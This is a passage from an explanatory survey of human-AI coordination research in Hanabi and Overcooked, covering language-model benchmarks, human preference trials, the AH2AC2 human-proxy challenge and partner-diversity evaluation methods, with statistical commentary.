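These players belong to a community that publishes and teaches its conventions, so casual players may not know the finesse. Knowing more conventions did not make people stronger players. Their games averaged 18.5 points, while level 5 averaged 24.2 when playing with itself. An agent that used the finesse with everyone would fail with beginners, but if it never used the finesse, it would miss what experienced partners were telling it.

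### Language models at the table

Language models don't need training games to start playing. Researchers can describe the position in words and ask for a move. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 models in teams of two to five, with ten games for each team size. They used three set-ups:

- Watson gives the model the current position and little else.
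- Sherlock adds strategy advice, asks the model to calculate probabilities, and lists the colours and ranks that each card could still have.
- Mycroft leaves out those lists. The model has to work out what everyone knows and keep notes from turn to turn.

In most cases, models that reason at length before answering scored above 13 points, while the others scored below 10. The best averaged between 15 and 18. In the Sherlock set-up, Grok 3 Mini scored 18.0 in teams of three and 17.4 in teams of four. Having to keep their own notes lowered the scores of the four models tested in Mycroft by between 1.2 and 3.7 points on average. Teams kept their points after losing their last life.

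Nearly all these teams consisted of copies of one model. In Mycroft, Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 with copies of itself, and o4-mini averaged 11.3. Ramesh and colleagues also tested mixed teams, each with one Grok 3 Mini and one to four copies of o4-mini. These teams scored between the two averages. In teams of five, the single Grok 3 Mini added about 1.7 points.

This is very different from SAD's drop from 24 to 3, but the researchers call the evidence preliminary, and it comes from one pair of models. It also doesn't show that the two models shared conventions. Players who give plain hints and take them literally can team up with strangers without losing many points, as the level-1 off-belief agents did, and the team's score would then depend mainly on each member's skill. Both models scored well below the 21 points that those agents earned without conventions, so they showed little sign of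 using sophisticated conventions that a stranger could misunderstand.

In *LLM-HANABI*, Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tried to measure understanding separately from the score. They tested 14 models, each in teams of five copies of itself. Whenever a model gave a hint, it recorded its reason and predicted how the receiver would interpret the hint. The receiver recorded its own interpretation, and another language model graded how well these statements matched.

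The models were better at interpreting hints than at predicting how other players would interpret them. Across the 14 models, game score correlated more strongly with interpretation skill (0.76) than with prediction skill (0.58), and Liang and colleagues concluded that interpreting a partner correctly matters more. The difference is weak evidence with only 14 models, and a generally more capable model would probably do better on all three measures. Every partner was also a copy of the same model, so a high grade could show only that a model can interpret and predict reasoning like its own.

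Scores also vary between benchmarks. DeepSeek-R1 came first in Liang and colleagues' test with 30 points out of 100, equivalent to 7.5 out of 25. Ramesh and colleagues report 14.2 for the same model in two-player games with a simple prompt, compared with 6 in an earlier benchmark. These differences make it risky to compare a language model's score in one study with a trained agent's score in another.

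### Does human text supply shared conventions?

Language models are trained on a great deal of human writing, perhaps including guides to Hanabi, so two models from different companies might have learned the same conventions without having played together. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested this idea in small games, including the one with the cat, the dog and the light.

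Models from different companies scored much lower than the 5 points they could have earned by removing the wall. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro recognised that any light code would be arbitrary but still decided that "on" should usually mean cat, while GPT-5.2 thought the natural meaning was dog. Human writing contains plausible reasons for both choices, and each model had found one for its own.

Copies of the same model didn't reliably agree either. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time when it played Alice. When the researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy, the rate fell to about 5%, and it switched the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so the signal carried no information. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, had found the safe solution under the original instructions, but they also used it less often when told their partner was a copy.

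The researchers also tried a reduced version of Hanabi with three colours, three ranks and a single life. Most failures came from mismatched conventions. Often the receiver assumed that every hinted card would eventually be playable, a convention human players call the Good Touch Principle, but the partner hadn't followed it when giving the hint. The models had evidently picked up this convention but didn't apply it consistently enough for a partner to rely on it.

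Shared language did help in a game where one player shows a card to indicate which of the partner's cards is the target. Models that chose each move from a written description matched earlier human scores and used the same strategies as people. They could reason about the cards' features, for example by choosing the most similar card. In another game, where players had to pick the same lever, the wording made coordination harder. One lever paid slightly more and another had a big red arrow on it, and some models chose the higher-paying lever while others chose the one with the arrow.

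Hayler and colleagues then added an instruction to avoid any signal that could be swapped for an equally good one. This is much the same idea as Other-Play, expressed in words. In the cat-and-dog game, the instruction raised the average score of GPT-5.2 teams from 4.5 points to 5.0, and that of Grok 4.1 Fast teams from −0.75 to 5.0. But it lowered scores in a similar game with ten rounds, where players had time to establish a code. The same models averaged 83 and 96 points out of 100 without the instruction, but played safe every round and scored exactly 50 with it.

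More capable models were not reliably better at this. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the safe option more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol chose it far less often than the older GPT-5.2. Hayler and colleagues also criticise the scores in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, because the strongest players received a program's deductions and teams kept their points after losing all their lives. The first objection does not apply to the mixed teams, which played without those deductions, but both models in those teams worked from the same detailed instructions, which separately developed assistants would be unlikely to share.

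## Hanabi with people: when the score and the human partner disagree

Hu and colleagues' trial with board game club members measured only the score. A team can score well even if the person finds their AI partner baffling, and that person may then stop playing with it if they have a choice. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, therefore recorded scores and also asked players what they thought of their partners.

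### Twenty-nine people and two partners

Siu and colleagues compared SmartBot, the program with hand-written rules, to an Other-Play agent, whose training discourages private colour codes. They expected people to score higher with the Other-Play agent and so to like it more. Ross Allen, one of the researchers, explains in MIT Lincoln Laboratory's account of the trial that people generally like something better if they do well with it.

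Each of the 29 participants played a practice game and then three games with each agent. The researchers varied which agent came first and didn't tell players which one they were playing with. After every game, players rated twelve statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Some were about performance, such as "The team is playing well." Others were about the partnership, such as whether the player understood the agent's intentions, felt comfortable with it and trusted it. At the end, players answered eight questions comparing the two agents.

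To compare the scores, the researchers used a linear mixed-effects model. Without its terms for combinations of factors, it looks like this:

score = b₀ + b₁ · agent + b₂ · experience + b₃ · set + b₄ · game + u + e.

Here "agent" is the partner the person played with, "experience" is the person's self-rated Hanabi experience, and "set" and "game" record when the game took place. Each person's general tendency to score high or low is u, and e is whatever remains, such as the luck of the deal. Without u, six games by one strong player would count as evidence from six different people.

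Scores did not differ significantly between the two agents (p = 0.709). If the agents were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 71% of the time. People scored higher in their second set of games than in their first (p = 0.009), probably because they were learning.

The preferences were much clearer. Players favoured SmartBot on all seven questions about which agent was better, including which they preferred, trusted and understood more. They were split only on which agent took more mental effort, partly because some had given up on working with Other-Play. "I gave him information and he just throws it away," one player said. MIT Lincoln Laboratory wrote that all 29 players preferred SmartBot, but the paper reports only that the average answers differed significantly from neutral.

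### What a null result from 29 people can show

A p-value of 0.709 doesn't mean that the agents were equally good. To show that, the researchers would have had to decide beforehand how large a difference they would ignore, and then show that any larger difference was implausible.

A rough estimate from the published figures suggests that the trial could have missed a real difference between the agents of about two points per game. For ten of the 29 players, the three-game totals with the two agents differed by 17 points or more. If such differences follow a bell curve centred near zero, their standard deviation is about 18 points, or 6 per game. The average over 29 players then has a standard error of 6/√29, or about 1.1 points, so the 95% range extends a little over two points on either side of the observed difference. A two-point difference would be meaningful because shared conventions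 are worth about three points in Hanabi.

A small trial can still detect a large effect, and the preference for SmartBot was large. Differences in score do not explain it. Three players each reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, and over three games they scored 57, 68 and 70 with it, compared with 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. Yet all three chose the strongest possible preference for SmartBot.

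Experts rated Other-Play much lower than novices did, though the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues counted the 19 people who rated their own experience above 5 out of 7 as experts and the other ten as novices. The researchers suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which an unpredictable partner makes impossible. In its account of the study, MIT Lincoln Laboratory presents the finding as a warning, because experts are likely to be the main users of such systems.

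The statistical tests for this comparison treated each person's three ratings as if they came from three different people, which overstates the certainty of the result. The gaps are probably real, since they exceeded one standard deviation on four of the five statements compared, but the novice group had only ten people.

### Predicting the ratings of 241 people

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, looked for ways to predict such ratings without human players. They had AI agents play 125 games in each pairing and measured how each agent behaved. Then 241 people each played four games with one agent and four with another, and the researchers ignored the first game of each set.

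The eight agents in this trial were the rule-based programs SmartBot and HolmesBot, Other-Play and the related method Any-Play, three levels of off-belief learning, and an agent that moved at random. After each set, players rated their partner on teamwork, trust, predictability, mutual understanding and how well the team would do in future. The researchers added up these answers to get a teamwork rating from 0 to 35.

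The table shows how strongly several measures correlated with that rating.

| Measure | With the random agent | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the human partner | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Self-play score | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Score with unrelated AI agents | 0.37 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Variety of actions | −0.09 (not significant) | 0.30 |
| Instantaneous coordination | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Discarding a card known to be playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |

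The random agent scored about one point with itself and received the lowest ratings, so including it makes most measures look more useful. The right-hand column excludes it and is the better guide. The correlation of 0.20 in that column means the score a person achieved with an agent accounts for only about 4% of the variation in ratings.

Agents' scores with unrelated AI partners did not predict how people rated them. Other-Play and Any-Play had the highest scores, at 16.4 and 16.1, but people rated both poorly. The off-belief agents scored between 12.5 and 14.8 and received some of the highest ratings. The ratings also showed that people can prefer a learned agent to a rule-based one, a question left open in 2021. A different pool of AI partners could have produced a different correlation between scores and ratings.

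Instantaneous coordination measures how much one player's action reveals about what the partner does next. It is the mutual information between the two actions,

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ],

where p(a, b) is the probability that action a is followed by action b, and p(a) and p(b) are the probabilities of each action on its own. Suppose Ann gives colour and rank hints equally often. If Ben always plays a card after a colour hint and discards one after a rank hint, the measure is 1 bit. If his choice has nothing to do with her hint, it is 0. The measure doesn't show whether his response was sensible, because it would also be 1 bit if he always did the reverse.

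The researchers expected ratings to peak at a moderate level of coordination, because players who coordinate too little ignore each other and those who coordinate too much may neglect plans that take several turns. They therefore fitted an upside-down parabola instead of a straight line. A parabola can fit data more closely than a line, so its correlation of 0.33 is not strictly comparable with the others.

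Each correlation for the measures taken from AI-only games used hundreds of ratings, but those ratings covered only seven agents, excluding the random agent. Adding one or two more agents could change the order of the table considerably.

The correlation with human scores compares individual people, whose luck and tastes vary even with the same partner, so it can be low even if the agents with the highest average scores are also the most popular. The off-belief agents did score higher with people than Other-Play and Any-Play, so the scores and ratings agreed in that comparison.

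### Dominated moves

A move is dominated if another available move gives a better result whatever the other players do. Siu and colleagues counted two kinds in Hanabi: discarding a card known to be playable, and playing a card known to be unplayable. They considered only the immediate result, since people can't calculate far ahead. Over a whole game, discarding a playable card is occasionally right, for example when the partner holds a copy of it and the team needs a hint token.

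With the random agent excluded, teamwork ratings were 9 points lower for each additional percentage point of turns on which an agent discarded a playable card. That is about a quarter of the scale, but the other agents made this mistake on at most 0.5% of their turns, so a difference of a full percentage point is well outside the data. Playing unplayable cards had no significant correlation with the ratings until the researchers also excluded HolmesBot, which tended to lose too early to have many chances to make that mistake. The correlation was then −0.16.

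Players could press a button when a partner's move seemed questionable, which gave more direct evidence. In 43% of the plays people flagged, the agent had played a card known to be unplayable, and in 13% of the discards they flagged, it had discarded a card known to be playable. Both mistakes were rare in AI-only games, so people seem to have noticed them. But most complaints about discards must have had another cause, so a filter that blocked dominated moves would remove only some of the annoyance.

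### Do the two trials agree?

In the 2025 trial, SmartBot and Other-Play received similar teamwork ratings. Siu and colleagues write that this largely supports the 2021 finding, but in that study the scores were similar and the ratings differed sharply. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe Other-Play as an agent known for poor human ratings.

The difference in players' experience may explain the discrepancy. About two-thirds of the 2021 players were experts, and the novices rated the two agents similarly. In 2025, only 93 of the 241 players rated their familiarity with Hanabi at 4 or more out of 7. A group of mostly newcomers should rate the agents about the same.

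The study design may also have mattered. Every participant in the 2021 study played with both agents and compared them directly, whereas each 2025 participant played with only two of the eight agents, so few could compare this pair. Splitting the 2025 ratings by familiarity would help separate the two explanations. Until then, the preference for SmartBot is best treated as a finding about experienced players.

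In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) also found that people preferred a rule-based partner to a learned one. Each of 94 students played two games with another person, two with Piers, a program whose rules came from human play, and two with Rainbow, a learned agent. On a six-point scale of how cooperative the partner seemed, human partners averaged 4.1, Piers 3.7 and Rainbow 2.4.

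Before giving their ratings, players learned whether they had played with a person or a machine, so attitudes to AI may have affected the small gap between people and Piers. Those attitudes can't explain the much larger gap between the two programs, Piers and Rainbow. But Rainbow had trained only with Piers, so it is a poor representative of learned agents in general.

### Which partner people choose

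People can rate a partner easily and without giving anything up. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, also observed what people did when they could leave. In their game, Coins, two players collect coins in their own colours. Under the basic rules, a player earns a point for taking any coin, but the other player loses two points if the coin is in their colour. The researchers trained a selfish agent and a generous one, and made a clumsy version of each by overriding about half of its moves.

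In the last of the three studies, 301 people played one round with one of these agents and rated its warmth and competence. They then chose whether to play the next round with the same agent or alone, knowing that their points would earn them money. Each step up in perceived warmth roughly doubled the odds of staying with the agent. Perceived competence made no significant difference, and the two ratings together predicted the choice better than the person's score did.

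In the first two studies, people tended to prefer agents that seemed less competent, once warmth was taken into account, possibly because a skilful selfish agent does more damage. This can't happen in the same way in Hanabi, where an agent cannot gain at its partner's expense. In the trial by Attig and colleagues, ratings of cooperativeness correlated more strongly with perceived competence (0.67 to 0.84) than with warmth (0.43 to 0.59).

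Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, studied partner choice in a game with a shared team score. A person and an agent each steered a marker to catch moving targets worth different numbers of points. The 287 participants tried two agents at a time and picked the one they preferred.

One agent ignored what the person was doing and often caught targets the person was already chasing. When targets were scarce, its teams scored the most, but people chose it only 20% of the time. Another agent left alone any target the person was chasing. Its teams scored almost as much, and people chose it 65% of the time. Neither the person's points nor the agent's noticeably affected people's choices. People preferred agents whose contribution was closer to their own and, when targets were scarce, agents that didn't take their targets.

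People's ratings of the agents predicted their choices with 81% to 84% accuracy, compared with 62% for scores and other measures of play. This comparison somewhat overstates the ratings' advantage, because people gave them shortly before choosing and both probably reflected the same impression.

Scores and preferences often agree. In Yang and colleagues' burrito kitchen, most people picked the highest-scoring agent. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) reports a trial with 119 people in which an adaptive agent scored higher than both of its rivals. People also rated it higher than one of them for trust and smooth teamwork.

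### Should liking a partner count as cooperation?

One reason to count people's dislike of a partner is that it can change how they behave. Some of the 2021 players stopped trying to work with Other-Play, and one told the researchers that its play had given them a headache. Three games may be too few for this to affect the score, but over months of work a person who has stopped giving hints will probably lower it. If using the system is optional, they may stop using it. McKee and colleagues therefore treat partner choice as a stand-in for the decision to adopt an AI system.

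Ratings can also show who did the work, which a team score does not, and the people in Mayer and colleagues' trial clearly cared about this.

But a pleasant partner may be less useful. When targets were scarce in that trial, people most often chose an agent that went for the least valuable targets and left the best ones to the person. They chose it 67% of the time, although its teams scored less than those of the agent that ignored people. In Coins, some participants admitted taking points from the generous agents because it was easy. McKee and colleagues warn that a measure can stop being useful once it becomes a target. An agent trained to earn high ratings might learn to give way even when its partner is making a mistake.

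Ratings might also change while the agent's decisions stay the same. Allen predicted that people would trust Other-Play if it could explain its strange moves afterwards. Such an explanation could help a player anticipate the agent's next move, which would improve cooperation, or it could merely reassure them. To tell which, researchers would have to check whether the player predicted the agent's moves more accurately after hearing the explanation.

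These objections are good reasons not to combine ratings and scores into one number, since a popular but unhelpful agent could then get the same result as an effective one that people refuse to use. They are weaker reasons to leave preferences out. The player who scored 70 points with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot strongly preferred SmartBot, but neither Lincoln Laboratory trial let players choose a partner for another game in which they were paid by the point. That choice would be more informative than a rating because it would show how much of their score people would give up for a partner they liked.

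## The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge: trained stand-ins for people

The two Lincoln Laboratory trials needed 270 people to compare eight kinds of agent. Anyone who wants to test a ninth has to recruit new players, who will differ from the first group in skill and taste. In 2025 Dizdarević and colleagues proposed replacing the people with trained models, so that every agent could play with the same partners at little cost. Earlier Hanabi researchers had built such human proxies but kept them and their data private, so nobody else could repeat the tests. The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge offers any research team the same set of proxies.

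### Building the proxies

The proxies learned from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games on the website hanab.live. The players follow the H-Group conventions, a published collection of techniques that includes the finesse. Players of different strength choose and combine these techniques differently, so the games vary in style.

Dizdarević and colleagues began with behaviour cloning. The clones predicted people's next moves well but, like other cloned models, played badly in unfamiliar positions. When copies of a clone played together, the two-player versions scored zero in 11% and 18% of games, and the three-player versions in 76% and 66%.

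The researchers then improved each clone by self-play, with a penalty for leaving human-like play, as Bakhtin and colleagues had done with Diplodocus. Training minimises

L(θ) = (1 − λ) · L_RL(θ) + λ · D(π_BC ‖ π_θ).

The terms are:

- θ, the adjustable numbers in the proxy's network;
- L_RL, the usual loss in reinforcement learning, which rewards changes that raise the self-play score;
- π_BC, the policy of the original clone, which stays fixed;
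- π_θ, the policy of the proxy, which starts as a copy of the clone;
- D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, averaged over the positions the proxy meets;
- λ, the weight of the penalty, which was 0.2 or 0.3 for the two-player proxies and 0.1 or 0.15 for the three-player ones.

In a single position, D is the sum over all moves a of π_BC(a) · ln[π_BC(a) / π_θ(a)]. Suppose the clone would give a hint 90% of the time and discard 10% of the time. A proxy that discards only 1% of the time has a divergence of 0.14, while one that reverses the clone's rates and discards 90% of the time has a divergence of 1.76. The penalty is therefore small when the proxy makes the clone's occasional mistake less often, but large when it adopts the opposite habit.

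The researchers trained a new clone and improved it with eight different penalty weights to see what the penalty contributes. The table shows five of them. Each agent played 5,000 games with itself and then predicted people's moves in games it had not seen.

| Penalty weight λ | Perfect games | Zero-score games | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 143 | 0 | 33% |
| 0.01 | 247 | 0 | 43% |
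| 0.13 | 1,599 | 0 | 61% |
| 0.20 | 1,821 | 0 | 63% |
| 0.70 | 1,166 | 113 | 67% |

With no penalty, the agent never scored below 13 when paired with a copy of itself, and its average was higher than the clone's. But it scored poorly when paired with the clone, because it had lost the human conventions it started with. With a very strong penalty, it stayed close to the clone and kept some of the clone's weaknesses.

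The final two-player proxies average 22.6 and 23.0 points when playing with copies of themselves, and the three-player proxies average 20.9 and 21.2. All four score zero in fewer than 0.4% of games.

### The rules of the challenge

Participants can study 3,079 of the recorded games, 1,858 with two players and 1,221 with three. The organisers keep the other games and the proxies private. Agents play with the proxies through an online interface that sends them only what a player would see. A team registers its experiment in advance and receives a key for a single run of 1,000 games with each team size. The results go on a public leaderboard.

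If teams could practise with the proxies, they could train agents to exploit the proxies' quirks. One leaderboard entry suggests how much extra access could help. The organisers trained a best response to a clone of the entire dataset, which participants did not have, and it averaged 22.59 points with the two-player proxies. The same method averaged 19.41 when it used only the public games. Some of the roughly three-point difference may come from having more data on how people play, and some from training with the kind of clone that the proxies were developed from, but the scores don't show how much comes from each.

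An optional second task asks the agent to predict people's moves in unseen games. The score is cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the agent gave to the move the person made. A probability of one half gives a score of 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.6, so lower is better.

### The first leaderboard

Dizdarević and colleagues tested nine agents. The last row shows the proxies playing with each other.

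| Agent | Two players: mean | Two players: median | Prediction loss (two players) | Three players: mean | Three players: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 | 1.33 | – | – |
| Best response to a cloned human | 19.41 | 20 | 10.82 | 11.89 | 12 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 16 | 3.52 | 11.55 | 6 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 | 7.81 | 12.87 | 18 |
| Clone improved with the penalty | 12.76 | 15 | 0.96 | 14.03 | 16 |
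| Self-play | 10.16 | 14 | 12.60 | 6.34 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | 9.91 | 0 | – | 14.62 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 0 | – | 14.38 | 18 |
| Clone of the public games | 2.12 | 0 | 0.86 | 3.31 | 0 |
| Human proxies | 22.76 | 23 | 0.54 | 20.86 | 21 |

Off-belief learning, which starts from the literal content of hints, came first with two players without any human data. The researchers concluded that current methods can't make good use of a small number of human games. The second row partly contradicts this. The best response had practised with the clone of the public games. That clone scored only 2.12 with the proxies, but the best response scored 19.41. An agent can evidently learn a lot about the conventions from a very weak player.

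The clone also predicted people's moves better than any other entrant, but it played worst with the proxies. The best-response agent showed nearly the opposite pattern. This suggests that predicting a partner and cooperating with one are different skills, at least on this measure.

Many of the means are far below the medians because a team that loses its third life scores zero. Other-Play's median with two players was 19, but its mean was 13.91. If it averaged about 20 points in the games it survived, it lost all its lives in about three games out of ten. DeepSeek-R1 scored zero in more than half of its two-player games even when its instructions described the conventions, so its mean of 9.91 implies an average of about 20 in the games it survived. A few misread hints seem to account for its low mean, since the rest of its play was good enough for a high score.

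DeepSeek-R1 played only 100 games with each team size. When most scores are either zero or around 20, the standard error of an average over 100 games is about one point. Learning the conventions clearly helped it with two players, but its lead over the improved clone with three players could easily be due to chance. Language models have become much stronger since early 2025, so these scores are best treated as historical. The documentation for the challenge (AH2AC2) links to the leaderboard for later entries.

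The three-player results are also harder to interpret because they partly measure self-play. The organisers try every arrangement of seats, including games in which two copies of the visiting agent play with one proxy, and the copies can use habits that only they share. Off-belief learning is missing from the three-player results because no trained three-player version was available.

### How much the proxies resemble people

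In unseen two-player games, the person's move was the proxies' first choice 63% of the time and among their top four choices 95% of the time. Three-player proxies matched 43% or 44% of moves. Several moves are often reasonable, so even two experts would not always agree. Unless we know how often they would, it is hard to tell whether 63% is close to the highest match rate a proxy could reach.

Dizdarević and colleagues also compared the proxies' general behaviour with people's. Information per play measures whether a player knew the colour and the rank of each card they played, from 0 for neither to 1 for both. It averaged 0.44 in the human two-player games and 0.43 and 0.44 for the proxies. When a hint was possible, people gave one on 47% of turns and the proxies on 45% and 48%. However, a proxy could match these averages while giving its hints at different moments from people.

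The researchers reviewed every move in one game between proxies and found that 88% followed the conventions. They describe the mistakes as human-like, usually caused by applying the wrong convention. That description fits some mistakes less well, such as one player's failure, on three successive turns, to play a blue 3 that it should have played under the conventions.

To see how cloning affects particular conventions, Fukushima and Puphal trained a clone on 1,700 of the challenge's public two-player games and had it play with a level-5 off-belief agent. The clone learned the common convention that a newly colour-hinted card is usually playable, but not the finesse. People succeed there far more often than the hints' literal content predicts, whereas the clone failed about 6 percentage points more often than it predicts. With so few cases, the true figure could be anywhere from 22 points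 more to 13 points less.

A clone of the level-5 agent, trained on the same amount of data, kept most of that agent's habits, so cloning itself does not explain the missing finesses. Finesses are rare, and the public games probably contained too few for the clone trained on them to learn when to make one. Fukushima and Puphal did not test the challenge's own proxies, which learned from about 60 times as many two-player games. Those proxies may have kept the finesse, since in the experiments with the level-5 agent, clones became more faithful as the data grew from 1,858 games to 20,000.

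This matters for the leaderboard because off-belief agents almost never use the finesse. If the proxies don't use it either, they can't penalise an agent for failing to understand it, but an experienced human partner would. The effect on the average score would probably be small, since such plays make up only about one in a hundred in the public games.

The recordings have a larger bias, toward games that went well. The two-player games used to build the proxies averaged 23.1 points, and none scored zero. The hanab.live games that Fukushima and colleagues collected without a minimum score averaged 18.5. The proxies were therefore trained on hardly any games that went badly, although a game with an unfamiliar partner is quite likely to go badly.

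The proxies' networks don't change during a test, but they take the whole history of a game into account, so an unexpected hint can alter how they interpret the next one. Dizdarević and colleagues argue that this lets the proxies recognise a partner who uses different conventions. But the proxies learned how to respond from self-play and from games between people who shared conventions, so a person might respond differently. They also start every game afresh, whereas the people in the Lincoln Laboratory trials improved from one set of games to the next.

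Games between people and machines could provide a check on the proxies. Fukushima and colleagues analysed an older set of these games, in which people played with three rule-based agents. Two of the agents chose hints to suggest a particular action, and the third did not. People took about the same risks with all three. Based on the hints' literal content, the cards they played should have failed 38% to 41% of the time. The actual failure rate was 14% with the best partner and 34% with the worst. People apparently kept reading meaning into hints that contained little, and a good proxy should make the same mistake.

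No people played with the proxies in the 2025 paper. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports an earlier Hanabi trial with people that offers some support for learning from recorded play. It tested two agents, using random usernames and added delays to hide that they were not human. One was a best response to a cloned human, and the other used search constrained to stay close to human play. With a varied group of players, both agents scored higher than human experts did. Experts scored higher with each other than with the agents, though there were few games of each kind. The ranking of partners may therefore depend on which people a proxy imitates.

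### Partners who want something else

The proxies all play for the highest score, like the people they learned from. People in other games often have other preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from an Overcooked kitchen where onion soup is quicker to make than tomato soup. Fictitious Co-Play agents learned to make only onion soup, because all their practice partners played for points. When a partner started a tomato soup, the agent added onions and ruined it.

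Yu and colleagues gave each practice partner a hidden reward,

R_w = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_mφ_m,

where each φ records whether a certain event has just happened, such as someone picking up a tomato, and each w says how much the partner likes or dislikes it. They picked the weights at random, trained a partner for each set, and discarded partners that behaved alike. Their agent, HSP, then practised with these partners and with ordinary score-seeking ones.

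For any fixed way of playing, some hidden reward provably makes it a sensible choice. This guarantee is weak because a reward of zero for everything makes every choice equally sensible. The method depends on researchers listing the events that people care about.

In the tomato kitchen, with a scripted partner who kept putting tomatoes in the pot, HSP scored 278 points and the three rival agents scored between 16 and 23. In a trial with 60 people, twelve for each of five kitchens, participants found HSP the most helpful partner when they could play as they liked. In the tomato kitchen, only HSP added tomatoes to a tomato soup that someone had already started.

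The trial also showed a weakness in models cloned from human play. In Counter Circuit, HSP scored slightly lower than MEP with Carroll and colleagues' human model but clearly higher with real people. Yu and colleagues found that the cloned models' games covered only a narrow part of what people did in the kitchens.

### ZSC-Eval: choosing test partners for variety

Partners with preferences can also be used for testing. In *ZSC-Eval*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) generate many such partners, adding the game's own score to each one's hidden reward so that none sabotages the team. The researchers then have to choose a small set that tests different skills.

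Picking the partners who differ most from each other does not guarantee this. A cook who stands still and a cook who wanders around in a corner behave differently, but the best reply to both is to cook alone. Wang and colleagues therefore compare the best responses. For each partner i, they train an approximate best response and count how often it causes each event, which gives a list of numbers θᵢ. Best-response diversity, or BR-Div, is the determinant of the matrix K whose entries are

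Kᵢⱼ = θᵢ · θⱼ.

For two partners whose lists are each scaled to length 1, the determinant of K is 0 if both need the same response, because every entry is 1 and 1 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 0. The determinant is 1 if one partner needs someone who only fetches onions and the other needs someone who only serves soup, because the off-diagonal entries are then 0. The program looks for a set of partners with a high determinant, then adds earlier, less skilled versions of them.

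The score also takes the partner into account. Best-response proximity, or BR-Prox, divides the team's score by what the partner's best response would have achieved:

J(agent, partner) / J(best response, partner).

An agent that earns 60 of a possible 80 points with a weak partner gets a ratio of 0.75. If it earns 120 of a possible 200 with a strong partner, its ratio is 0.6, although the team scored twice as much. The final figure averages the middle half of these ratios. By this measure, the agents that Wang and colleagues tested did worse with expert partners than with moderate ones, a difference that raw scores would tend to hide.

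The method needs no recordings of people, but it needs a list of events, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that no list will cover everything a real partner might want. The method may also favour HSP, which was trained with partners generated in nearly the same way.

### Ranking agents as people do

A proxy doesn't have to play exactly like a person to be useful in a test. It has to put agents in the order that people would. Wang and colleagues checked this by ranking five agents in two kitchens with real people, with their generated partners, with a cloned human and with self-play agents. They compared the rankings by Spearman's correlation,

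r = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between an agent's two ranks and n is the number of agents. A value of 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

In Coordination Ring, the generated partners and the cloned human both had a correlation of 0.90. In Counter Circuit, the correlation was 1.00 for the generated partners, 0.60 for the cloned human and 0.10 for the self-play agents. But the fifth agent, a plain self-play agent, came last in every ranking, which raises all the correlations. Without it, the cloned human's correlation in Counter Circuit falls from 0.60 to 0.2.

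Biswas and colleagues' trial, which counted useful hand-overs between cooks, included the other four agents in the same kitchen. The table also shows their ranking by average score with people.

| Agent | People (Wang and colleagues) | People (Biswas and colleagues) | Generated partners | Cloned human | Self-play partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSP | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| FCP | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
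| MEP | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| COLE | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The two groups of people ranked the agents in nearly opposite orders, with a correlation of −0.8. The ranking from the generated partners agrees perfectly with one group's and hardly at all with the other's. The trials may have used differently trained versions of each agent, and they had different participants and instructions. Whatever the cause, matching a single human trial is not enough to validate a proxy.

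A sound validation would have two separate groups of people and the proxy all play with the same trained agents, which should be fairly close in strength. The agreement between the two groups' rankings of the agents shows how stable the human ranking is. The proxy passes if its ranking agrees with each group's about as well as the groups' rankings agree with each other. Some of the agents should come from methods that have nothing in common with the proxy's own training, because a proxy may rank similarly trained agents too high.

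Dizdarević and colleagues call for a different trial, in which people would play with the proxies and with other people and compare the two. That would show whether the proxies make convincing partners, but testing agents with convincing partners could still produce the wrong ranking. One encouraging comparison comes from Siu and colleagues' trial with 241 people, in which off-belief agents scored higher than Other-Play agents. Tests with the proxies put the two methods in the same order. Most of the people in the trial were newcomers to Hanabi, so this part of the ranking seems to hold outside the community that the proxies imitate.

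## Unfamiliar AI partners: Melting Pot, Concordia and the game benchmarks of 2026

A human proxy takes thousands of recorded games to build and can play only the game in those recordings. Other researchers test agents with unfamiliar AI partners in many different games, instead of trying to imitate particular people.

### Melting Pot: joining a group of strangers

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) begins with the example of a company that sells self-driving cars. The company can't know whether its cars will be a small minority among human drivers and rival firms' cars or will soon make up most of the traffic, so they have to drive well in both cases.

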